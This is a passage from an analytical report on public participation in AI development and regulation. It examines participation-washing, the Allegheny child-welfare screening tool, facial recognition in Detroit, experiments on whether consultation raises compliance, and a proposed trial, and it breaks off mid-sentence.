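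| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers, because a project that gave up on AI after talking to participants would not have led to a paper about designing an AI system. That selection explains the other figures less easily. Project leads picked the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved throughout. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once, so those participants had no later session where they could notice that something they said had been left out.

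Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with commercial practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance power over decisions. Only 11% of survey respondents said they involved people to give those affected more agency, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% to make the product easier to use.

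Practitioners mostly involved users and experts. Although 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public. For affected non-users, the figures were 32% and 11%. Kallina and colleagues found that practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. This result is weak evidence about the general public, because only about five respondents had involved the public.

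None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said that managers, either their own or a client's, had set the objectives. Eight said that outsiders mostly became involved late, once there was something to show them.

Input can also change or disappear when one team passes it to another. In some of the academic projects, specialists in human-computer interaction met the participants and then reported to the engineers. One person on such a project told the reviewers, "I hardly got to talk to them at all." In a company, the person who writes the summary may know which findings the managers hope for. An interviewee in Kallina and colleagues' study described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

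Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from participants could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about bad publicity. Nearly half said the main difficulty was getting colleagues to act on the findings.

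Commercial AI labs had similar problems a few years earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with nine practitioners in such labs and three experts on participation. The interviews took place between spring 2022 and winter 2022–23, before OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their large public exercises. The interviewees named 19 methods of participation, but the labs mostly used quick consultations late in development, often with professional experts instead of the public. Teams interested in participation tended to work apart from the teams that built products. One practitioner said their team did research and then gave "vague recommendations".

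These studies have weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of their 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and their sample was mostly male and based in the UK. They suspect that practitioners less interested in participation involve people even less. But employees who champion participation may blame managers for rejecting ideas that had real faults, and the study was not designed to collect the managers' views. None of the three studies followed individual contributions from a meeting to a decision, so they can show where input tends to get lost but not how much.

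### Participation-washing and arbitrary power

A consultation with little influence becomes participation-washing only when the organiser uses it to justify what participants could not change. For example, a bank may make a limited but honest request by telling customers that it has already chosen a lending model and only wants help with the wording of refusal letters. Advertising the model as "designed with our customers" would then be participation-washing, even if the marketing department did not know how little the customers had discussed.

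One expert told the Ada Lovelace Institute about meetings on technology where the people in charge took the expert's presence "as affirmation of what was going on". The same expert described most consultation by technology companies as "window dressing" or a way to get feedback on a product. Some practitioners were so worried about exploiting communities that they wondered whether to avoid public participation altogether.

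A practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. The review argues that token involvement can be worse than none if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful. Two hours may be enough to improve a refusal letter, but a session does harm if it is people's only chance to object to the model and the agenda leaves no room for objections. Organisers can reduce this risk by stating beforehand which decisions are still open and by never citing attendance as evidence of support.

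A more basic criticism applies even to sincere organisers. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Maas and Inglés argued in 2024 that participation is arbitrary power presented as democracy as long as developers decide whom to include. Power is arbitrary when its holders can use it as they please, without answering to the people it affects. A developer might invite its harshest critics this year, but if it can exclude them next year without giving a reason, they take part only by its permission.

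The criticism is about choices that nobody can challenge, so developers don't answer it by replying that somebody has to choose the participants and that the company is responsible for its product. The choice would be less arbitrary if an independent body drew the participants by lot, or if excluded groups could appeal under published rules. The developer would still decide whether to hold the exercise and act on the results, which is why Maas and Inglés call for legal arrangements and different forms of ownership.

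### The argument about official records

Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena doubt that legal requirements are enough either. Their October 2026 paper, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, bases this argument on the paperwork of participation.

1. A public agency can account only for what it has recorded.
2. It settles the categories for recording participation in advance, through tender documents, review templates and report formats.
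3. The input that would restrict the agency most does not fit those categories. This includes demands not to use a system, challenges to its basic premise, and testimony about wider injustice.

A form with a field for "concerns about data security" has no place for "stop scoring poor families", so an agency can consult people in good faith and still fail to record their most important objections. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify society to administer it.

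To test the idea, they examined 22 documents about three American cases: eight on a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on facial recognition in Detroit and seven on surveillance rules in Oakland, California. They collected official documents about participation and added one document by a community group for each case. Both researchers then coded every document with five questions in mind:

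- Does it quote community members, paraphrase them, count them or leave them out?
- What words describe their input?
- What words justify the decision?
- Where in the document does their input appear?
- What did they say elsewhere that is missing here?

Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had "been a priority for the County throughout the project" and gave the number of meetings. Readers learn what the county did, but not what anyone said at the meetings.

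This kind of close reading depends on judgment, and Pandey and Saxena settled their disagreements by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed. The position of a passage can be especially misleading, because an appendix may have room for a fuller account than the main text. Pandey and Saxena treat an appendix as a sign that input was peripheral. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), about a newer programme that uses a predictive model for referrals, puts its summary of stakeholder meetings in an appendix.

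### Allegheny County: who spoke for families?

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. The tool searches county records and gives a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a judge is to remove a child from home within two years. Staff decide whether to investigate, but the highest scores lead to an investigation by default unless a supervisor overrides it.

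Allegheny County's project began in 2014 with a call for bids to build predictive tools, so the county had chosen the type of solution before it heard from the community. In its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county responds to a question about whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the tool by listing six meetings. Three early ones were for outside organisations and funders, and the other three were open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The county says their feedback "influenced the project", but in that answer it does not name anything that changed.

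Hornby Zeller Associates, the consultants who evaluated the launch for the county, describe the meetings as a way of informing people about a decision. According to their report, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), many of those who came found the presentations encouraging, but one said that the presentation had not changed in two years. The outsiders they interviewed were a family court judge and people from service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, and none was interviewed as a parent.

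Pandey and Saxena conclude that professionals stood in for families, who appear in the documents only as sources of data. This is mostly persuasive, but they leave out the "consumer groups" that Hornby Zeller Associates list among those at the meetings. These groups might have included parents who had used the county's services. The evaluation does not say who belonged to them or what they thought, so it is unclear whether any parent spoke.

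People at the meetings asked about privacy, and presenters replied that the tool used only data the county already held. The meetings also covered whether the tool might worsen racial or economic disparities. Presenters said it could make decisions more consistent and leave less room for unconscious bias. The county later left race out of the model, after its researchers found that including it did not significantly improve accuracy. The evaluation does not link this decision to anything said at the meetings.

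Pandey and Saxena found no official response to a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. The county's data include publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and families who pay for private care tend to leave fewer such records. An ethical review completed for the county before the launch approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives, but a score that accurately predicts removals can still be an unfair reason to investigate a family.

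The tool's developers eventually heard from families directly. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government* describes workshops with families and professionals in New Zealand and the United States. Two of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped to build the Allegheny tool. They published the results in 2019, almost three years after the tool came into use. Pandey and Saxena cite the publication as evidence of the objection about poverty.

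*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers. Their views of predictive tools were mostly negative. Participants said that the tools perpetuate racism and widen surveillance, that the money would be better given to families, and that families should have more say in how agencies use the tools. In a review of research on such tools, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) summarised the participants' objections and wrote that these "did not appear justified".

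The county has a serious answer to the charge of racism. It cites research that found the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in the share of the highest-risk reports that staff investigated, from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Pandey and Saxena cite a different study, in which the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% and staff reduced it to 9%. The findings are compatible, because staff who use the tool may treat families more equally than staff without it or the tool alone.

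But a smaller racial gap does not resolve the other objections. The first version of the tool cost $1,185,424, including its evaluations, and the county could have compared its results with what the same money might have achieved as direct help to families. The evidence on race is also not a reason to deny families more say. The county reports that it changed its policies for using the tool partly in response to front-line staff, so it was able to act on input from inside the organisation.

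The county consulted more widely about a later project. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists feedback sessions with judges, doctors, service providers and families who had received preventive services, with a focus on fathers. It states that "all input was incorporated into the development process". Readers cannot check this without a list of the input, and if a father and a judge wanted opposite things, the county could not have done both. The county's web page on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool still lists community engagement among the steps before the 2016 launch, so that step could not have included views that parents formed from living with the tool.

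### Detroit: opposition recorded and overridden

In Detroit, people who opposed any police use of facial recognition could say so at public hearings. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the city's police signed a contract for the technology with DataWorks Plus in 2017, without public input or the city council's approval. They used it with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Civil rights groups opposed it at several council hearings. On 29 September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate said that victims of crime wanted the police to have every possible tool, and the council extended the contract.

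Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as a preference about public safety that another preference could outweigh. Tate's reply did not answer Petty's point, because victims wanting more tools does not show that this one is fair to Black residents. But victims of crime are also affected, and a council may give weight to their interests. A survey of residents could have tested whether victims agreed with Tate, but not whether the technology was just.

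The evidence about what the council did with Petty's testimony is also limited, because it comes from a report by WDET, a local radio station, and not from the council's minutes. A news report has room for only a few quotations, so other council members may have answered Petty in remarks that were left out.

The campaign contributed to a 2021 council ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. But an exception for "exigent circumstances" (emergencies) lets the police continue or expand surveillance without the council's approval. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the approval process moves into closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the rule.

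After years of organising, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena regard this as evidence of a separate harm, that people lose the capacity to act politically when institutions keep collecting their testimony without answering it. One campaigner's remark cannot support a claim that broad, but consultation organisers who want people to come back still have good reason to answer them.

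### How well the argument holds

Officials may write down a fundamental objection without treating it as something they have to decide. Pandey and Saxena make a stronger claim, that demands not to deploy a system and the challenge to treating poverty as risk were absent from every official record they studied. That is too strong for two cases. The county's 2024 review, which appears to be one of their 22 documents, lists the objection that the money should go to families, and by their own account the opposition to the contract in Detroit is on record.

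Documents also reveal little about influence that nobody recorded, such as when an official might leave a meeting with doubts and quietly change a threshold. Pandey and Saxena reply that they are studying what happens to input in the official record, which interviews with officials could not reveal. That justifies relying on documents, but they also draw conclusions about when participation can restrain an agency. To support those conclusions, they would need to compare successive drafts of the tool's policies or ask the people who revised them.

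Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for contrast and included Oakland, where the council must consider a citizens' commission's advice, as a partial success. Contrasting cases can show how objections get lost but not how often. All three cases are American and involved organised opposition, and Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that they have not tested the argument elsewhere. They say a single well-designed exercise would refute it if it made a public agency genuinely accountable for an AI system without outside legal authority. They found no such exercise in the literature they reviewed, but a possible counterexample could be dismissed on the grounds that, for example, the agency was not "genuinely" accountable.

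A case in St. Paul, Minnesota, supports their emphasis on outside pressure. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* describes how parents and teachers there blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children might enter the juvenile justice system. They did so by organising a campaign against it rather than by giving feedback on its design.

An organisation can be right to reject what people ask for if the evidence contradicts it, the law forbids it, or participants want incompatible things. In child welfare, the interests of a parent under investigation can conflict with those of a child who is too young to attend a meeting. Allegheny County could therefore be justified in keeping its tool even if most parents opposed it. OpenAI also gave reasons for holding back some changes that many participants were open to. An outsider can judge such a decision only if the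 organisation states the objection fairly and gives a reason that answers it.

### Four checks for any exercise

A reviewer can first establish whether refusal was possible by asking the organiser what result would have stopped the project and checking in the contract whether stopping was still an option at the time. If no result could have stopped it, the exercise may still have improved the system, but the organiser cannot present it as consent.

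A reviewer should also find out who wrote the summary and whether participants could correct it before it reached decision-makers. Comparing the summary with a recording or participants' own notes will show whether "don't do this" has become "concerns about this". The summary template should include a place for objections to the whole project.

Participants should see the final decision as well as the summary of their input. Otherwise, the bank's shift worker might approve an accurate summary and never learn that executives had postponed the change. If the organiser promised to report back, a reviewer can ask to see the message and its date.

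The last check is whether the organiser explained each rejection. With thousands of participants, the organiser can answer each distinct proposal instead of each person. The reason has to address the objection that people actually made, which Tate's reply to Petty did not. The bank could publish a log like this imaginary one:

| What the participant said | What the bank decided | Reason | Participant's response |
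|---|---|---|---|
| "No computer should judge me on it." | The head of lending refused to drop the model but let applicants ask for a human decision first | In the bank's tests, staff working without the model turned down more shift workers who would have repaid | "I still disagree, but I would use the human option." |
| "Look at my whole year, not last month." | The head of lending accepted this, starting in March | Yearly income predicted repayment better | "That is what I meant." |
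| "Tell me before you check my phone records." | The legal team accepted this | The bank needs permission in any case | "You still haven't said what happens if I refuse." |

A log can also be incomplete, so a reviewer should contact some participants, including any who left early, and ask what they said that is missing from it.

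## Does taking part make people and firms comply later?

A log like the bank's helps a reviewer check whether an organisation answered the people it consulted, but not whether anyone will follow the resulting rules. Organisers often also promise that people will obey more willingly if they are given a say. Compliance means behaviour that meets a rule's requirements. Surveys of attitudes cannot show whether taking part increases compliance, because a firm can approve of a rule and trust the officials who wrote it, yet still break it.

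### Three possible mechanisms

Suppose a financial regulator drafts a rule requiring lenders to offer every rejected applicant a human review. It asks some lenders to comment on the draft, and a year later those lenders comply more often than the rest. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, distinguish three mechanisms that could explain such a difference.

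The lenders may have come to see the regulator as more legitimate, meaning entitled and competent to make the rule. They may have learned about the rule earlier and understood it better. Or their comments may have led the regulator to make the rule easier to follow.

A change that makes a rule easier to follow can help or harm the people the rule protects. *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019) describes a helpful change to a Vietnamese rule on hazardous chemicals. Officials had based their draft largely on the internal standards of one state-owned company, whose chemicals caused only fires that water can put out, so the draft required water-based extinguishers everywhere. A firm whose chemicals needed another kind would have had to break the rule to protect its workers properly. Officials corrected the mistake after several firms pointed it out.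 But small firms also asked for exemptions because safety measures cost too much, and granting these would have raised compliance by requiring less of firms.

The right policy depends on why taking part might raise compliance. If people comply because they learn what the rules require, the regulator can send out a leaflet and save the cost of a consultation. If they comply because their comments improve the rules, officials have to read the comments and act on them. If they comply because being consulted makes the rules seem legitimate, consultation may help even when it produces no useful comments.

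### Procedural justice

The idea that giving people a say makes a decision more legitimate comes largely from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the way a decision is made, separately from the result. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker published an influential book on it in 1975, based on experiments with legal disputes. People tended to find a procedure fairer if they could present their own case, even though someone else made the decision.

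Tom Tyler, another psychologist, applied the idea to everyday obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Tyler argued that people who regard an authority as "appropriate, proper, and just" feel obliged to follow its rules, and do so without threats of punishment or promises of reward.

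Interviews of this kind leave it unclear whether better dealings with the police lead people to obey the law, since people who seldom break the law may have better dealings with the police for that reason. They also rely on people to admit their own offences. A stronger test would be to give a say to a randomly chosen group and then observe how everyone behaves, including those who had no say.

### 1,200 firms and a chemical-safety rule

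Malesky and Taussig ran such a test in and around Hanoi, starting in October 2014. Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting the chemicals rule, and the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close government ties, consulted firms about it. The researchers started from a tax register with 18,701 firms in relevant industries. Most had closed or did not use chemicals, but 2,635 were suitable, and 1,200 of these agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned these firms to three groups.

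| Group | What the firm received | Firms at the start | Firms a year later | Remembered the draft a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A video about the chamber's work on consultation in general | 388 | 265 | 20% |
| Information only | The draft, a summary of 11 costly clauses and a video explaining them | 295 | 205 | 45% |
| Consulted | The same information, then questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it | 517 | 360 | 58% |

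In April 2015 the consulted firms also received a report on how the ministry had revised the draft. About 13 months after the first visit, the chamber offered every firm free advice from a chemical-safety auditor. The auditors did not know how the experiment worked. They interviewed a manager, asked to see the factory floor and, if the firm agreed, scored it on the ten clauses that remained in the final rule. About 30% of firms had dropped out by then, at similar rates in all three groups.

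In both rounds, managers said whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose by 24 percentage points among consulted firms, from 50% to 73%, and by 17 points among the others, from 52% to 69%. The difference, about seven points, is the effect of being consulted. Most of the rise also occurred in firms that weren't consulted, perhaps because even the control firms had seen an encouraging video and received an offer of free help. Malesky and Taussig caution that this result depends on a single question about managers' opinions.

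Whether firms let the auditor into their factories is a better measure, because it records something they did. Before statistical adjustment, consulted firms were about eight percentage points more likely to do so than information-only firms, and about six points more likely than control firms. Information alone made no detectable difference, although it more than doubled the share of managers who remembered the draft. Sending the April report to 97 randomly chosen information-only firms also made no detectable difference to access or compliance, so ignorance of the rule was evidently not the main obstacle.

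The paper's results section reports that consulted firms complied with an average of 40% of relevant clauses, compared with 35% for information-only firms and 36% for the control group. The introduction gives 42% for consulted firms, apparently by adding the estimated effect of being consulted, about five points, to the control group's average. But the researchers estimated that effect by comparing consulted firms with information-only firms, which complied slightly less than the control group. The gap between consulted and control firms is closer to four points.

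### Counting a refusal as a broken rule

All these compliance figures depend on a strong assumption about firms that refused inspection. Of the 830 firms in the second round, 38% met the auditor but would not let the auditor see the factory floor. Malesky and Taussig scored all of these firms as complying with nothing, reasoning that a firm that keeps an expert out probably has something to hide.

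Fear of bribery may also have led some firms to refuse. In the study's own data, half of the firms that refused thought officials might use the regulation to extract bribes, compared with 43% of those that agreed. A manager with that fear has reason to turn away a visitor with government connections even if the firm stores its chemicals correctly.

The assumption matters because it turns a difference in access into a difference in compliance. Suppose a share *a* of the firms in a group let the auditor in and comply with a share *c* of the clauses, while the firms that refuse comply with a share *r*. The group's average is then

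*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

If two groups differ only in how many firms let the auditor in, the gap between their averages is

(*a*₁ − *a*₂) × (*c* − *r*)

Firms that admitted an auditor complied with 61% of the clauses on average. With an eight-point difference in access and *r* set to zero, the formula gives a gap of 0.08 × 61, or 4.9 points. The researchers measured an unadjusted gap of 5.2 points between consulted and information-only firms. Almost all of the apparent gain in compliance could therefore come from the additional firms that admitted an auditor. If the firms that refused actually complied with 30% of the clauses, the formula gives a gap of 2.5 points, and if they complied with 61%, it gives no gap.

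In Malesky and Taussig's own checks, the effect remains statistically significant only if the firms that refused complied with no more than about 32% of the clauses, and it disappears if they complied with around 60%. A method that makes weaker assumptions puts the effect of consultation between a fall of 5.9 points and a rise of 7.8.

Consultation may still have made factories safer. If it persuaded some badly run firms to admit an auditor, their low scores would have hidden improvements at other consulted firms. Refusals matter less in districts where more than 80% of firms gave access, and there compliance was about six points higher among consulted firms. But those districts had only 207 firms, too few to rule out chance.

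The experiment's best-supported finding is that firms became more willing to allow inspections. This is useful to a regulator with few inspectors, though the researchers had not listed inspection access as a measure of compliance in their preregistered plan.

### Being asked without being heard

Chemical-safety experts judged that 28% of the consulted firms had made a comment substantial enough to help improve the rule. The rest answered only the multiple-choice questions or wrote something too vague to use. When Malesky and Taussig excluded the firms with substantial comments from the analysis, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effects on access and compliance grew. *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, is therefore misleading when it attributes the gain to firms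 "who gave feedback".

Every firm faced the same final rule, so changes to its text cannot easily explain a difference between the groups. Information cannot explain it either, because the information-only firms had the same information. The most likely explanation is that being asked was enough to cause the difference.

There are two reasons to doubt this comparison. The firms without useful comments had selected themselves, and the researchers could match them to other firms only on visible traits such as size and industry. Those firms had also answered questions about each clause, which may have made them think they had influenced the rule. A year later, 91% of consulted firms agreed that commenting had improved their opinion of the rule.

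This result is awkward for anyone who wants participation to give people power. A regulator could hold a consultation, ignore every answer and still find more factories willing to admit inspectors the following year, so participation-washing would work at least once. The workers might even benefit if the rule was already good, but the managers would have given their time in the false belief that their answers mattered.

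An earlier paper suggests that taking part can reduce compliance. In *The danger of not listening to firms*, Malesky and Taussig (2017) found that taking part in designing a regulation made Vietnamese firms more likely to comply only if they saw the government as responsive. Firms that took part but thought nobody had listened were less likely to comply than if they had not taken part. The firms themselves judged how responsive the government was, so general distrust of the state might explain both their sense of being ignored and their poor compliance.

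The later experiment was meant to test this by varying how the government responded to comments, but too few firms made useful comments for the test to work. The two results are compatible if firms trust a first invitation to comment but lose that trust when nothing changes as a result. The consulted firms in the experiment had taken part only once and had received a report on the revisions within months. Malesky and Taussig ask how long firms would keep believing in a consultation that was only for show.

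It is also unclear how much influence the firms had. The main paper traces three changes in the rule directly to their comments, while the 2019 paper says that business participation altered eight of the 11 clauses. It rates two of those changes as making the rule safer, three as making it less safe and three as neutral. One of the less safe changes reduced the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres in the draft to 15.

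The 2019 paper also examined whether consulting a few firms can win over the rest, since no government can visit every business about every rule. In an online survey, 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City, far from the consultation, compared old and revised clauses without knowing who had suggested the changes. They were 21% more likely to approve of a change if it had come from other firms. This preference appeared mainly among managers the researchers had asked to think about workers' safety, not among those asked to think about business performance. This is mild evidence that the firms' suggestions did more than cut costs.

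When researchers told managers that other firms had taken part in the consultation, the managers saw state regulation as less corrupt but thought no better of the particular changes. Publicising a consultation may improve a regulator's reputation, but the survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, so it cannot show that firms outside the consultation would comply more.

### A vote in the laboratory

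The Vietnamese firms could comment but not decide. Studies of people who make their own rules have often found good compliance. Farmers, for example, are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves. But farmers who can agree on rules may be the kind of people who keep them. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of voting from the effect of what kind of people vote for a rule.

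They recruited 276 students at Brown University and put them in groups of four to play a game in pairs, for money. Each player chose to cooperate or defect and earned these points:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| You defect | 60, or 48 with a fine | 40 |

Without the fine, a player always earns more by defecting, although both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to introduce the fine. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and made the choice itself, and told the players which it had done. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some whose group had chosen it and some for whom the computer had.

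| Player's own vote | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

In the first round after the vote, choosing the fine by vote raised cooperation by 24 points among players who had wanted it, but did not raise it among those who had voted against it. Those opponents did cooperate more for several later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but this effect faded.

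The game may explain some of the result. With the fine in place, cooperating pays more only if the other player cooperates with a probability *p* such that

50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed 30/32, or about 94%. Players therefore needed great confidence in each other. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that the vote did not work simply by revealing what other players wanted. However, *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper that confirmed the finding in their data, found no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

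Dal Bó's review of laboratory research, *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, covers other studies in which democracy changed behaviour as well as the choice of rules. The effect probably depends on the situation, and may be most relevant to AI where each company would hold back if it expected its rivals to do so, as in Landemore and Tang's proposal for an agreed pace of development. A bank's decision whether to answer a rejected applicant on time depends much less on what other banks do. The players also had a vote that could settle the matter, which few AI consultations offer.

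### People who lose the vote

Compliance matters most among people who did not want the rule. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI tools could strengthen it.

The study's 181 participants, recruited online in the United States, voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. They then saw a simulated decision that went against them, whatever they had chosen. Participants were randomly assigned to do one, both or neither of two activities. One was an earlier 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. The other was exploring a display that placed other participants along a range of opinion and included recordings of those people's experiences.

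The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Its effect on people's stated willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34 (90% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), and was not significant at the 5% level. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on their willingness to abide by the decision.

The two tools also worked poorly together. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse when they lost. One participant said that if a decision had gone the right way, "they must have listened", but that losing would have felt like not being heard.

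This is a reason not to read too much into the Vietnamese result. Being asked can raise people's expectations as well as their goodwill, and they may judge whether anyone listened by whether they won. But the participants had no rule to comply with, since no employer was going to pay $30 an hour because of the vote. The researchers had also chosen which profiles to display so that public opinion would seem to match the result. An organiser who did this in a real decision would deceive people about what others thought.

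### Negotiated rules that ended up in court

Some American agencies go beyond consultation by using negotiated rulemaking, in which they bring companies, trade associations and citizens' groups together to agree on the text of a rule before publishing a draft. Supporters expected less delay, fewer lawsuits and better compliance because they thought people would keep to terms they had accepted.

*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that people who helped negotiate rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned more, were more satisfied and found the resulting rules more acceptable than people who took part in ordinary rulemaking. They also rated the process more highly if the rule benefited their organisation, but this did not fully explain their greater satisfaction. Small organisations had more difficulty finding the time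 and expertise that negotiation required.

Satisfied participants sometimes still went to court. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined every negotiated rule that the EPA had completed and found that opponents challenged six of the 12 in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. It also found that negotiation saved at most three months on average, and that this saving disappeared when the study included three unfinished rules.

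A negotiated agreement can still be challenged in court, as happened with a rule on cleaner petrol. The American Petroleum Institute took part in the negotiations but sued within ten days of the final rule's publication because the agency planned to publish data that refiners considered confidential. A trade association for tanker lorry companies, which had not taken part, sued because the rule made its members liable for fuel that failed to meet the standard. The negotiations had exposed the rule's details to close scrutiny, but they did not bind absent groups or even every group that took part.

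Philip Harter, who had done much to develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed the analysis. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that the procedure had still not delivered its promised benefits.

None of this directly contradicts the Vietnamese experiment, because neither side of the American debate measured compliance. A company may sue over one clause and obey the rest, or ignore a rule without ever suing. The lawsuits do count against the simpler belief that people who helped to write a rule will accept it. Freeman and Langbein show that participants can like a rule better, but the procedure's supporters only hoped that this would lead to compliance.

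### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured compliance with a rule about AI, and Fulay and colleagues used AI only as a tool for consulting people. Using this research to claim that public participation makes AI companies comply is therefore an argument by analogy.

The analogy is weakest on who took part. In Vietnam, the chamber consulted the firms that had to obey the chemicals rule, not the workers it protected. With AI, the people organisers most want to involve are usually those the rules would protect. If a regulator asks rejected borrowers what a fair review would involve, the borrowers may come to think better of the regulator, but the bank has to provide the review. The bank's managers might not change their view of the regulator, or might think worse of it if they thought their critics had written the rule. In Oakland, for instance, the police have failed to follow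 surveillance rules that residents helped to shape.

Affected people could still improve compliance in other ways. They may know which requirements a bank could meet on paper without changing anything, and help officials tighten them. Borrowers who helped write a right to human review will know it exists and may complain when a bank ignores it. A bank may also find it harder to dismiss a requirement after hearing the reasons for it from the people affected. These effects are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

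The Vietnamese evidence applies more directly to people who have to carry out a rule. The nurses and doctors in the Geneva workshops helped decide when a patient should be able to ask for a human review, and staff like them would have to provide it. Staff whose employer consults them before restricting their use of chatbots are in a similar position. In both cases, if the organiser chose at random whom to consult, it could check whether those who took part follow the rule more often than colleagues who did not.

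The effect in Vietnam was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which officials seldom consulted. Large AI companies that already meet ministers and employ lobbyists are unlikely to feel more respected when they receive a consultation form. They may also have the resources to use the consultation to weaken the rule. Small businesses that buy AI systems are more like the Vietnamese firms.

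The Vietnamese firms also had their own reasons to follow good advice, because a chemical fire can destroy the factory and kill its owner. When a bank's model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, however, most of the harm falls on the borrower. Malesky and Taussig say further research should test whether consultation works for rules on food safety or the environment, where the firm bears less of the damage, and the same doubt applies to fair-lending rules.

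Consultation cannot produce measurable compliance until someone has defined what counts as a breach. A breach is harder to define for fair treatment than for a rule setting the distance between chemicals and a wall.

### A trial that could settle it

A regulator could test whether taking part affects later compliance by trying out draft guidance before making it binding. Few countries have enough banks for a reliable experiment, but many have thousands of employers that use software to screen job applicants. Suppose the guidance requires an employer to tell rejected applicants that it used such software, and to have a person review the rejection within ten working days if the applicant asks.

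Officials would write one version of the guidance on their own, then a second with people whom hiring software had rejected. Each employer in the pilot would receive one version at random. The regulator would also use separate random draws to decide which employers to consult, what kind of reply they get, and whether employers learn who shaped the guidance.

| Comparison between employers | What it would reveal |
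|---|---|
| Those asked to comment, and those given the same information without being asked | Whether being asked raises compliance |
| Among those asked, those who get an answer to each suggestion, and those who get a general summary | Whether a proper answer adds anything |
| Those with the applicants' version, and those with the officials' version | Whether employers follow guidance shaped by affected people more or less often |
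| Among those with the applicants' version, those told who shaped it, and those not told | Whether knowing about the applicants' role changes employers' behaviour |

To keep the versions fixed, officials would save the employers' comments for the final rule, and would tell employers this when asking for comments. After the pilot ended, they would also tell every employer about the applicants' role.

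The regulator should measure compliance without needing employers' permission, because refusals made the Vietnamese result hard to interpret. Trained testers could send in invented applications, wait for a rejection, ask for a human review and record whether they got one in time. The testers should not know which group an employer is in. An ethics committee would have to approve the invented applications, which take up some of employers' time, and the regulator should agree not to fine anyone based on the pilot.

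The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between compliance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each side of a comparison needs about

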